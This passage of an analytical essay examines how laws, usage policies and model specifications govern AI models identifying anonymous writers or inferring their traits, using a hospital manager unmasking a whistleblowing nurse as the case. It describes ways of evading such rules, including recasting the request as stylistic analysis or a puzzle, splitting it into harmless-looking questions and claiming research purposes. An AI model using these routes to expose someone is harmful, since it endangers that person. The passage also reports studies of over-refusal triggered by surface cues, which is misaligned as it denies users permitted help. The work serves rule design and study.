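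It is also unclear what the nurse has "manifestly made public". Anyone can read her post, but she used a pseudonym so that readers wouldn't connect it to her. The manager could argue that she published the remarks about her meals. The nurse could reply that she never published a fact about the health of a named person. Her argument seems better, because the model, not the nurse, connected the remarks to her name.

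Article 9 does much less to protect the name itself. A name is personal data, but it falls outside the special categories unless linking it to the post reveals something within them, such as union membership. The GDPR's ordinary rules still require the hospital to have a legal basis for identifying her. The hospital might claim a legitimate interest, which a court would weigh against her interests and rights. Tracing someone who is endangering patients would be a better reason than punishing a whistleblower, which would be a poor one, but the model usually has only the manager's statement of the reason.

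The EU is also considering amending the GDPR through the separate Digital Omnibus, which still had to go through the legislative process when Addleshaw Goddard reported on it on 1 July 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. That could make it easier to train a model on web text, but it would not obviously help a manager who asks the trained model for a conclusion about a particular person.

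### Company usage policies

An AI company's usage policy governs what its customers may do, so it can forbid the manager's request even if the model would answer it. The versions described here date from 2024 and 2025, so developers should check them against the companies' current policies.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies contain bans that closely resemble those in Article 5, but one is much wider. It forbids classifying individuals by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, for example by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. The data doesn't have to be biometric, so inferring the nurse's religion from her forum post would be forbidden. OpenAI also forbids profiling people or distributing their private information without authorisation, and this clause probably best fits unmasking a pseudonymous author.

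Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids collecting or misusing private information without permission, and tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Its ban on inferring emotions is wider than the AI Act's, which covers only workplaces and schools. Its ban on sorting people by race, religion and similar traits applies only to biometric data, so a developer who wanted to stop a model from inferring these traits from text would have to rely on the more general privacy clauses.

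Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 is even more general. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. These exceptions make sense for a historian studying the *Federalist Papers*, but they also give other people a reason to claim a scholarly purpose they don't have.

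Companies can't enforce all of this through the model's answers. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that some violations of its usage policies are difficult to address this way because they depend on what people do with an answer. For example, the manager's stylistic request may look identical to a literature student's until the manager disciplines the nurse. OpenAI deals with such violations mainly through other systems.

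### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec contained a privacy rule that neither users nor developers could override, because it was at "root" level, the highest of five levels of authority. Under this rule, the model had to refuse "requests for private or sensitive information about people", including information that the user could already find on the web. Whether information counted as private depended partly on context. For example, the model could give out a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal mobile number.

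Read literally, a ban on responding to "requests for" private information can be evaded by asking for a stylistic analysis, which doesn't look like such a request. Most of the examples also involved looking information up. But OpenAI marked as a violation one response in which a model planned to work information out by generating likely email addresses for a company's employees and testing which were real. This suggests that OpenAI did not mean to exempt personal information just because the model had deduced it.

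Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI told models to treat disallowed content "in disguised form", such as in code or in another language, as if they had given it openly. A model that hid the nurse's name in the first letters of a poem would still be disclosing it. OpenAI also barred models from supplying new disallowed material "even for seemingly legitimate research or analysis purposes", so a manager's claim to be a linguist should not have changed the model's response.

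An important exception allowed models to transform or analyse text that the user had supplied, even if the output would otherwise be disallowed. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds little risk. The exception could seem to cover the manager's request too, since the manager already has the nurse's post and is asking for an analysis of its style.

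However, OpenAI limited the exception to "material drawn from the user's own input" and told models not to infer missing parts of disallowed content. The post contains long sentences and British spelling but not the nurse's name, so on this reading the model could describe her style but not name her. It is less clear whether the model could infer traits, because OpenAI also permitted classifying text. Labelling a post as "probably by a non-native speaker" classifies the text and also makes a claim about its writer.

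On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced this version with one built around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The most relevant difference he reports is that the stated purpose of root-level rules now emphasises "exposing private personal information". Exposure is a better starting point than the wording of the request because it depends on what the model reveals.

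Mowshowitz also reports a new note that the model should not circumvent prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. This would presumably cover a model that declined to name the nurse and then had another AI agent do it. It less clearly covers a model that names her in the last line of a stylistic analysis, because only the request is indirect in that case.

These rules describe what OpenAI wants, but its models can behave differently. In *Privacy designed with intelligence*, OpenAI says it trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information. Yet when Desai and colleagues asked models, including one of OpenAI's, to name authors, the models almost never refused. Either the companies don't regard most of those names as private, or their training hasn't made the models follow the rule.

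### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's specification for Claude, which it calls a constitution, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. The January 2026 version of the constitution lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh against one another, along with creative work and access to information. It also has a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build biological weapons, but none concerns identifying an anonymous writer.

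Whatever a business customer instructs, Claude should not facilitate clearly illegal actions against its users, including privacy violations. In this case, that rule protects the manager, who is the user. The nurse is a third party who isn't in the conversation, so her protection depends on how Claude weighs her interests.

When Claude can't check the purpose of a request, Anthropic suggests that it imagine the same message coming from a thousand different users and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Many people who ask Claude to describe the stylistic habits in an anonymous post are probably curious or studying something. People who also want the author's name have a different mix of motives, and even the harmless ones don't usually need it. Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking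 pieces. This method suits recast requests well, but careful readers of the guidance could still disagree about whether Claude should name the nurse.

### One request under every rule

The table applies each rule to the manager's stylistic request, assuming the hospital is in the EU and the manager is acting on its behalf.

| Rule | Main trigger | Does it forbid naming the nurse? | What the text leaves open |
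|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, biometric categorisation | Biometric data and a listed trait | No | Whether writing style could ever be biometric, which would matter for inferring her religion or politics |
| AI Act, emotion inference | Emotion or intention, at work or in education | No | Whether the ban really requires biometric data, which would matter for inferring her mood or plans |
| AI Act, offence prediction | Profiling alone, used to predict a crime | No | Whether it covers a private hospital that asks about a future leak |
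| GDPR, Article 9 | Sensitive facts that the data reveals, even indirectly | Only if the link to her name reveals such a fact | How probable a deduction must be, and what a pseudonymous writer has made public |
| OpenAI usage policies, October 2025 | Profiling and use of private information | Probably | Whether her authorship counts as private information |
| Anthropic usage policy, September 2025 | Private data, tracking, biometric sorting | Open | Whether deducing a name counts as collecting private information |
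| Google prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Monitoring or use of personal data without consent | Open | Whether a single request is monitoring, and when a scholarly exception applies |
| OpenAI Model Spec, October 2025 | Private information in the answer, with an exception for the user's own text | Probably | Whether a guessed name is private information |
| Anthropic constitution, January 2026 | No single trigger; Claude weighs harms and benefits | Open | How much weight the nurse's privacy gets |

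## Writing the rule and sorting permitted analysis from forbidden inference

The published rules either leave open whether the manager's request is forbidden or only probably forbid it. A developer who wants a model to withhold the nurse's name but still discuss her prose needs a more exact rule, and the main decision is what that rule should depend on. The table gives a sample clause for each of five options, along with a recast request that the clause misses and a legitimate request that it blocks.

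| Basis | Sample clause | Misses | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Refuse any request that mentions a person's identity, ethnicity, religion or health. | The manager asks for a stylistic analysis and the closest match. | A researcher checks whether a model advises Black and White patients differently. |
| Method | Do not perform stylometry or authorship attribution. | The manager presents the post as a guessing game. | A student asks for Delta scores on the *Federalist Papers*. |
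| Conclusion | Do not state who wrote an anonymous text, or a person's protected attributes or hidden intentions. | The manager asks several narrow questions and combines the answers. | A novelist asks whether a model can recognise her own unpublished chapter. |
| Purpose | Identify writers only for research, journalism or legal work. | The manager claims to be a linguist. | A curious reader asks who wrote a Victorian hoax and gives no reason. |
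| Effect | Do not give an answer that is likely to harm the person it is about. | The manager claims to want to thank the author. | A teacher asks whether a student's essay copies a published article. |

### Words, methods and effects

A word list is easy to write and test, but it can distort research as well as block it. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice about health, pay and the law, varying only the clues to the user's race and gender. A clue could be a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "Black male". The researchers never asked a model to infer anyone's race.

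The type of clue affected the answers more than the group it signalled. Shifts in the models' answers correlated at about 0.98 when the same type of clue signalled Black and White users, but at about 0.66 when different types of clue signalled the same group. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favourable to Black users with some clues and less favourable with others. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several clues. A word list would block the explicit label but let names and dialects through, so an auditor could misidentify which group the model disadvantages.

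A ban on stylometry does little to stop a language model from naming a writer, because the model can do so without running Delta or counting function words, often by relying on the subject matter. The ban is also too broad. Desai and colleagues used nearly the same prompt to name a text's human author as they did for two tasks that don't identify a person: deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and deciding which company's model wrote it.

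Detecting AI writing is useful to teachers and editors, and current models are good at it. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. It did somewhat worse on recent news, where it flagged 0.5% of 812 articles that a specialised detector had classed as human.

Likely effect is closer to the reason for having a rule, but it depends on what the manager does with the name, which the model can't see. Some harms are also legitimate, such as the trouble a student gets into for copying an essay. Harm probably works better as the stated reason for a rule than as the test for applying it.

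The remaining options are to base the rule on the purpose of the request, which has serious defenders, or on the conclusion the answer reaches. A rule based on the conclusion is harder to avoid by rewording, and the model can check its own answer before giving it. Such a rule still needs exceptions for people like the novelist, and some way to handle a series of answers that together amount to a prohibited inference.

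### How much an answer reveals

A clause that only forbids stating a conclusion leaves room for answers that almost state it. One way to measure how far an answer goes is its likelihood ratio, the same kind of ratio that Mosteller and Wallace calculated for each word. Here it is how many times more probable the answer would be if the person had the trait than if they didn't. As before, multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a shift from probability *p*₁ to *p*₂ takes a ratio of

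*p*₂(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manager thinks the nurse has a 5% chance of having diabetes, or odds of 1 to 19. After the model interprets her remarks about meals on night shifts, the manager raises that estimate to 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The model's answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 19 = 28.5. A model would produce that ratio if, for example, it gave the same answer for 57% of nurses with diabetes and 2% of nurses without it.

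Privacy researchers already set limits this way. In *A Framework for High-Accuracy Privacy-Preserving Mining*, Agrawal and Haritsa consider a company that asks customers about their illnesses. Each customer's computer randomly alters the answers before sending them. In the main example, any fact with a probability below 5% before the company sees the altered answers must stay below 50% afterwards. To guarantee this, no true record may be more than 19 times as likely as another to produce a given altered record. The limit holds whatever the true distribution of illnesses is.

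Suppose a developer limits the ratio for each answer about a person to 10. The manager could ask three separate questions about the nurse's meals, shift pattern and sick leave, and each answer could have a ratio of 3, which is within the limit. If the answers are independent, their combined ratio is 27.

| Answers received | Combined ratio | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 14% |
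| 2 | 9 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 | 59% |

Three mild answers together reveal almost as much as the single blunt one, so the limit has to apply to everything the model has revealed about a person so far. The model should decline a third question that it could have answered if the manager had asked it first. This will sometimes look inconsistent to an honest user.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the answers are independent, meaning that once you know whether the nurse has diabetes, knowing one answer doesn't help you predict the others. Three answers based on the same remark about meals reveal little more than one. A model that multiplied their ratios would overestimate how much they reveal together and refuse too early.

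The model also can't count information it has no access to, such as questions the manager asked another company's assistant or knowledge the manager already had. *Randomization Resilient To Sensitive Reconstruction* (2012) gives examples in which published data respects a limit of this kind, but someone who also knows a person's non-sensitive details can infer more than the limit allows. The manager has the hospital's rota and staff list. Suppose the model's answer is only that the writer works nights and seems to have trained in Britain, and two of the hospital's 400 nurses fit. The probability for each of those two rises from 0.25% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 399, even though the answer never included a name. A sensible clause would refer to what a likely reader could conclude, including a reader who knows the workplace.

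Where to set the limit is less clear, because the effect of a given ratio depends on the starting probability. A ratio of 28.5 raises a probability of 0.1% to about 3% and a probability of 50% to about 97%. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes a varying limit for differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that the results barely depend on whether any one person is in the data. The paper compares the odds an outsider would give a sensitive fact if the person is in the dataset with the odds if the person isn't. In its example, the data holder tolerates a tenfold rise when the comparison starts very low, a doubling when it starts even, and up to a fivefold rise when the outsider already has strong beliefs.

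A limit for language models can also vary, but it can't be as precise. A statistical agency knows exactly how it added the noise, so it can calculate what a release reveals, but nobody can do that for a paragraph of free text. A developer can estimate ratios by testing a model on texts whose authors' traits are known. In a conversation, though, the model has to judge roughly, and the clause has to describe the limit in ordinary words.

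A limit on ratios would also miss baseless guesses like those Panda and colleagues recorded. Such a guess has a ratio of about 1, so a careful reader would learn nothing from it, but the manager may believe it. The clause therefore has to forbid the model from stating the conclusion, right or wrong, and separately limit how much its other answers reveal.

### Should a stated purpose count?

There is a reasonable case for giving weight to a user's stated purpose. Most people who say they are researching something probably are, and a model that ignores what they say will refuse some honest requests. Data protection law also considers why someone wants personal data. If a user lies about their purpose, the company has a clear ground for closing the account later, which it wouldn't have if the model had never considered the purpose.

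But a model can't verify the statement, and the manager can lie in one sentence. A stated purpose is good evidence only as long as it doesn't get the user anything. Suppose 80% of honest users who want a writer's name mention a research project, and 20% of those who mean harm do. Mentioning one then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of honesty, so it is some evidence. If the rule gives names to anyone who mentions a project, though, people who mean harm will learn to mention one, and the ratio will fall towards 1.

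I think the reply is right about naming living people, with two qualifications. A stated purpose can count against the user, since hardly anyone falsely claims to want to punish an anonymous writer. A purpose can also count in the user's favour if someone has checked it outside the conversation. Desai and colleagues had approval from the University of Maryland's ethics board to study the ICML reviews, and they published only aggregate results from that set, with no reviewers' names or review text. A company could give a project like theirs separate access without making the public model more likely to accept users' stated purposes.

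### Contradictions in existing specifications

Specifications can also give models conflicting guidance on this question. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction to "assume best intentions" in OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec was often in tension with the spec's safety restrictions. When a risky request might have been for research, a model could violate the restrictions by helping or the instruction by refusing.

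To find such conflicts, they drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They then had three models write requests that forced a model to choose between the two values in a pair because it couldn't fully satisfy both. They also made versions in which the user clearly favored one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a more varied set of about 300,000.

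Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for one value or the other, whichever was larger. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

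Zhang and colleagues checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec to find out whether disagreement pointed to problems in the specification. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. In the table, a model fails if the judges found its answer non-compliant or couldn't tell.

| 1,000 scenarios sampled from | At least one model fails | All five fail |
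|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Unsurprisingly, more varied answers include more failures. The last column is better evidence of contradictions in the specification, because if the judges fault five models that each try a different approach, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. Still, at least one model passed in about 95% of even the most disputed scenarios, so outright contradictions seem much rarer than disagreements.

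The judges also disagreed with one another. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and one judge flagged 48% of the answers while the other two flagged about 36%. In one case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the refusal broke the specification because the request fell under the exception for transforming text that the user has supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro defended the refusal under a different principle, which lets the model push back when a request runs against the user's own interests.

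*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave something out, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training have to settle the matter themselves, so a vague clause leaves the decision to them.

The stress test covered general conflicts between values, not rules about inference, but a developer could use the same method with requests that set a writer's privacy against a user's wish for a full analysis. Agreement between models would not be enough to show that the rule is sound, though. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the specification's instructions about presenting different points of view. Since current models almost never refuse to name an author, they might all name the nurse, and a test that measured only disagreement would not detect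 the problem.

### Repairing an ambiguous clause

Rewording a rule can be enough to make models interpret it much more consistently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One of the five most disputed rules was to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue", which is close to a rule against inference.

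In a second experiment, one model judged conversations using twelve ways of reading a rule, drawn from how lawyers interpret statutes. Some readings were narrow and based on the rule's wording, while others were broad and based on its purpose. The measure of disagreement was entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two. A rule that answers must "respect everyone's privacy", along with reputation, property and several other things, scored 0.345 on average. After another model revised it to say that answers must "not infringe upon" those things, the score fell to 0.096 on 5,000 conversations not used in the revision. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

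However, some of that improvement may have come from making the rule easier to satisfy. A soup recipe clearly doesn't infringe anyone's privacy, even though it doesn't obviously respect it. The new wording also doesn't settle whether naming the nurse is an infringement. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

Paired examples can show that intention. Suppose the original clause is "Do not infer private information about people from their writing." A reader can't tell whether an author's name is private, whether the clause covers the dead, or whether describing someone's spelling counts as an inference. The two examples in each pair below have almost the same analysis but different conclusions.

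| The model gives | The model withholds | What the pair settles |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the spelling, sentence length and tone of the nurse's post | The same description, ending with the blog it most resembles | Describing a style is allowed, but matching it to her is not. |
| A comparison of an unsigned essay from 1788 with essays by Hamilton and Madison | A comparison of the nurse's post with emails from the ward's staff | The clause protects living writers. |
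| A count of dialect features across 2,000 posts | What the same features suggest about one job applicant's family | Totals are allowed, but conclusions about one person are not. |

The developer should also include examples in which the wording changes but the decision doesn't. Whether the manager asks plainly who wrote the nurse's post, requests a stylistic analysis or poses a puzzle, the model should decline to identify her but describe her style. Specifications often fail to express this preference for a helpful refusal over a bare one. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence, Zhang and colleagues' judges passed both flat refusals and refusals that suggested safer alternatives.

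No set of examples will cover every request, so the clause also needs a reason. Suppose the manager asks which two employees would be best placed to comment on the post. None of the pairs mentions experts, but a model that knows the rule exists to prevent exposure can see that the two names might expose the nurse. A repaired clause might read:

> Do not state, hint at or act on a conclusion, even a guess, about which living person wrote an anonymous text, or about a living person's protected attributes or undisclosed intentions. Do not give answers that together would let a likely reader reach such a conclusion. These limits apply regardless of how the request is worded or what unverified purpose the user gives. The exceptions are facts that people have openly published about themselves under their own names, and projects that the company has checked in advance. Within these limits, analyse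 the text as fully as the user wants. Exposure can endanger people or lead to them losing their jobs, and a wrong guess can do the same to someone else. Most users can get what they need from an analysis of the text.

This is longer than the original and still leaves "likely reader" to judgement. He and colleagues tested rewording, not paired examples or reasons, so a developer can't tell from their figures how much these additions would help.

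### Ten cases

The table applies the repaired clause to ten kinds of request.

| Case | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed historical authorship | Allow | The writers are dead, and other scholars can check the evidence. |
| The user's own text | Allow advice on what makes it recognisable, but withhold the name | The model can't confirm who wrote it. |
| Plagiarism check | Allow comparison with possible sources | The conclusion is about copied passages. |
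| Court-ordered forensic work | Allow only as a checked project | Anyone can claim to have a court order. |
| Aggregate dialect research | Allow totals for large groups | No conclusion attaches to one person. |
| Bias audit | Allow tests of advice, but require a checked project for guesses about real people's traits | Guesses for an audit look the same as profiling. |
| Anonymous critic | Withhold the name | The user can answer the criticism without it. |
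| Job applicant's ethnicity | Withhold | The employer doesn't need it to assess the application. |
| Whistleblower | Withhold the name | Exposure invites retaliation. |
| A stranger's intent | Withhold guesses about hidden plans, but point out open threats | The guesses are unreliable, and an open threat needs no guess. |

The historical case is the easiest, and it covers much of the scholarship that made stylometry respectable. The model can name Madison as the author of the disputed Federalist papers, give odds, and explain which words distinguish his writing from Hamilton's. The permission should depend on the writer being dead, because a user could call a novelist who published under a pseudonym in 1995 "historical".

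Writers have good reasons to test their own text. Carrigan, in *Ask an LLM*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a page of an unpublished draft to find out how visible an author is to a model. Claude attributed it to a likely sociologist or social theorist who works on technology, partly because it cited Margaret Archer and used her terminology. A similar check would have helped the nurse before she posted, but the manager could paste in her post and claim to have written it. The repaired clause therefore lets the model say which references and habits make a text recognisable, but not whom they point to. This would significantly limit Carrigan's experiment, and even the list of clues could help a manager who knows the staff well. A company could allow some of this testing by letting people with verified names ask whether a text points to them and to nobody else.

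A plagiarism check compares an essay with possible sources and reports matching passages. The model may also say that the last two pages read as if someone else wrote them, because that is a remark about the text, but it shouldn't name a classmate as the likely ghostwriter. Checks for AI writing also belong in this category, and a false alarm can be serious. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for asking. The author was later cleared of misconduct.

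Forensic work can justify naming a living writer, for example when a court needs to know who sent a threatening letter. A court can limit the candidates, obtain writing samples lawfully and let the other side challenge the result. It would also need error rates for the specific model used, because these vary. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%. An ordinary chat offers none of these protections, even if the user has a court order.

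Dialect researchers usually want to know how groups use language, so a model can label thousands of posts and report the totals. Small groups need care because if only one person in the sample comes from a particular village, the total for that village describes that person.

Bias audits are harder to sort because some require the prohibited inference. Tonneau and colleagues' audit fits within the repaired clause because the model only gave advice. The song-lyrics study by Lafargue and colleagues doesn't, because it had to ask models for singers' gender and ethnicity across a collection of 2,973 artists. The researchers already had these details from music databases, so they learned about the models from the answers and little about the singers. But including the details in the prompt would have spoiled the test, and without them the request looks like an attempt to profile thousands of people.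 This makes the study a good candidate for checked access.

The anonymous critic might be a peer reviewer who has just recommended rejecting the user's paper. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of recent reviews from the *Nature* family of journals. The model can still summarise the objections, judge which are fair and help draft a reply without naming the reviewer. It can also help the manager by listing the nurse's claims about medication errors and suggesting which records would confirm or refute them. This is more useful than her name for fixing the problem.

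Instead of asking about an applicant's ethnicity, an employer could ask where the applicant probably grew up or which language they spoke at home. Those answers may reveal almost as much as stating the ethnicity would, so the clause has to cover them too. The model can still assess whether a cover letter is clear and whether its English is good enough for the job. An employer who needs ethnicity figures for equal-opportunity monitoring can ask applicants to disclose their ethnicity voluntarily.

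Refusing an inference seems most likely to endanger someone when the inference is about a stranger's intent. A user who receives disturbing messages may reasonably want to know whether the sender is dangerous. If a message threatens violence, the model should plainly identify the threat and suggest contacting the police. But a guess from tone about what the sender is secretly planning is of very little use. Even the fairly good hypothetical detector described earlier was wrong about more than 99% of the people it flagged, and a guess that the sender is harmless could reassure someone who should still be careful.

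## Training on examples of requests and refusals

To get a model to follow a written clause, developers usually start with example-based training, in which they show the model sample requests paired with the answers or refusals it should give. This can work very well on requests that resemble the examples. But any set of examples fits more than one rule, so the model may learn a different rule from the one in the clause.

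### From a request to a refusal

The developer first collects requests, which can come from user conversations, another model, or red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for requests on which a system's safeguards fail. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explains how the company trained GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, not to draw conclusions about people that a photo can't support. The requests came from red-teaming, and human reviewers checked them before adding them to the training data.

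Next, someone labels each request as permitted or prohibited and writes a target reply. When a user uploaded a photo and asked about the person's personality type, OpenAI's target reply was a one-sentence apology and refusal. The repaired clause for the nurse's post needs a longer target that describes her style and leaves out her name.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on these pairs. For each pair, the training program calculates a loss of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the target reply. If the target is a short refusal with a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9. The program adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the loss, which falls to 0.1 when the refusal's probability reaches 90%.

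A model that trained only on refusals could fit its examples by refusing everything, so developers mix in permitted requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined loss as

*L* = α × *L*(refusals) + (1 − α) × *L*(permitted requests)

where α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the refusals count.

Fine-tuning gives the model one good reply to each request, but no information about how bad the alternatives are. Preference training adds this. People, or another model, compare replies, and the developer uses their choices to build a reward model that gives each reply a score *r*. Under the usual formula, the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

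1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose the manager asks for a stylistic analysis, and the reward model gives 2 to a description without the name, 0 to a bare refusal and −3 to a reply that names the nurse. Judges should then prefer the description to the refusal 88% of the time, and the refusal to the reply that names the nurse 95% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies and the training program makes high-scoring ones more likely.

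A developer can also replace the reward model with an automatic check. A program can easily search a reply for the nurse's name, but it would have trouble spotting a hint that points to her.

### Six examples that fit two rules

Suppose a developer writes six examples to teach the rule "do not infer ethnicity". Each request comes with a job applicant's cover letter.

| Request | Mentions ethnicity | Answer would infer ethnicity | Target |
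|---|---|---|---|
| State the applicant's ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Pick the applicant's ethnicity from a list | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Estimate how likely each ethnicity is | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Summarise the letter | No | No | Answer |
| Correct the spelling | No | No | Answer |
| Say whether the tone is polite | No | No | Answer |

A model could get all six examples right by learning either the intended rule or the rule "refuse when the request mentions ethnicity". The two rules give different results only on other requests. A model that learned the second rule would answer an employer who asks where the applicant's family probably comes from, judging by dialect, because the request doesn't mention ethnicity. It would also refuse to help a personnel officer word a letter about the firm's ethnicity survey.

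A model could end up closer to the wrong rule after training. Suppose a simple model gives each request a score *s* and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^−*s*). After training, the three ordinary requests score −4, a 1.8% chance of refusal, and the three prohibited ones score 4, a 98.2% chance. The word and the inference together must therefore add 8 points. They always occur together in the examples, so the data doesn't determine how many of those points each should add.

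The usual training method favours whichever signal is stronger. If the model detects the word twice as strongly as the inference, the word adds four times as many points (6.4 against 1.6), because a stronger signal gains weight faster and each unit of weight then has more effect. The employer's question about dialect contains only the inference, so it scores −4 + 1.6 = −2.4, and the model refuses it 8% of the time. The model refuses the survey letter 92% of the time, because the letter contains only the word and scores −4 + 6.4 = 2.4.

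A large language model understands requests far better than this, so it may detect the inference easily. But a developer might not notice if it didn't. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and the two rules disagree on only 40. A model that follows the word-based rule would still get 99.6% of the examples right.

### Refusals that follow surface cues

Xue and colleagues tested whether harmless parts of a prohibited request can become cues for refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful requests in a training set while keeping everything else. For example, a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned small open models to refuse the harmful originals and tested the models on the harmless versions.

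When the training data contained only refusals, a Llama 3 model went from refusing 4% of the harmless versions to refusing all of them. That isn't very informative, since refusing everything was a perfect solution to the training task. Mixing in permitted requests gave better evidence. With α at 0.2, the model still refused 71% of the harmless versions, and 45% after GPT-4o had reworded them so loosely that some original details were lost. The model was therefore responding to something broader than any single word. The same could happen with stylometry if most training examples that mention function words end in refusal. The model may then refuse a student who wants to run Delta on the *Federalist Papers*.

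The structure of the target reply may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two signals in a prompt, its intent and its surface wording, and notes that safety datasets often put a stock refusal before the explanation. It hypothesizes that a model learns to associate the stock refusal with surface wording that also occurs in harmless requests. The paper tests this by changing the structure of the target reply while keeping the request and the content of the explanation fixed.

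Commercial models' refusals also respond to surface cues, though outsiders can't inspect how those models were trained. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for toxic content about a group. The resulting 32,800 prompts formed sets that differed only in the nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation named. A model that followed a rule against demeaning people would refuse all of them.

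GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the same request more often for some groups than for others. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities for every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least refused. Among religions, the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Llama and Gemini refused more often for transgender people than for men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Khorramrouz and Levy also found that Llama often produced content about a group it had refused to target when they asked for it indirectly.

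The study shows that changing only one word in a request can change whether a model refuses, but not why. The companies may have trained on more examples about some groups, or the models may have treated content about frequently persecuted groups as more harmful. With 800 requests per group, fairly small differences can be statistically significant.

The study also provides little evidence about how models handle recast requests for a prohibited inference. Its main test changed the group but kept the wording, so it didn't show whether models recognize a reworded request for the same conclusion. The models also had nothing to infer, because every prompt named the group openly. The study is more useful for choosing training examples for a rule on protected attributes. If the examples mention only a few ethnicities, the model may protect those better than others, so developers should vary the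 group as well as the phrasing.

### Faces and voices

OpenAI has trained several models to refuse to make inferences about people, and its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include some before-and-after figures. GPT-4V was supposed to refuse three types of request about people in photos: identifying them, inferring sensitive traits such as age or race, and making "ungrounded" inferences, meaning conclusions that the image and text don't justify. Guessing someone's job from a photo is usually an ungrounded inference.

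OpenAI drew finer distinctions for GPT-4o, which accepts speech. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) again treats questions about a speaker's intelligence or religion as ungrounded and says the model should refuse them. But the model should answer a question about accent with a hedge, such as saying that the person sounds British. It should refuse to identify a speaker by voice unless the words explicitly identify the person or are a famous quotation.

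| Model | Behaviour tested | Earlier version | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Refuses to identify people in photos | Not given | Over 98% |
| GPT-4V | Refuses ungrounded inferences | Not given | 100% |
| GPT-4V | Keeps those refusals short, as intended | 7.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | Identifies a speaker when it should | 70% | 83% |
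| GPT-4o | Refuses ungrounded inferences and hedges on accent or nationality | 60% | 84% |

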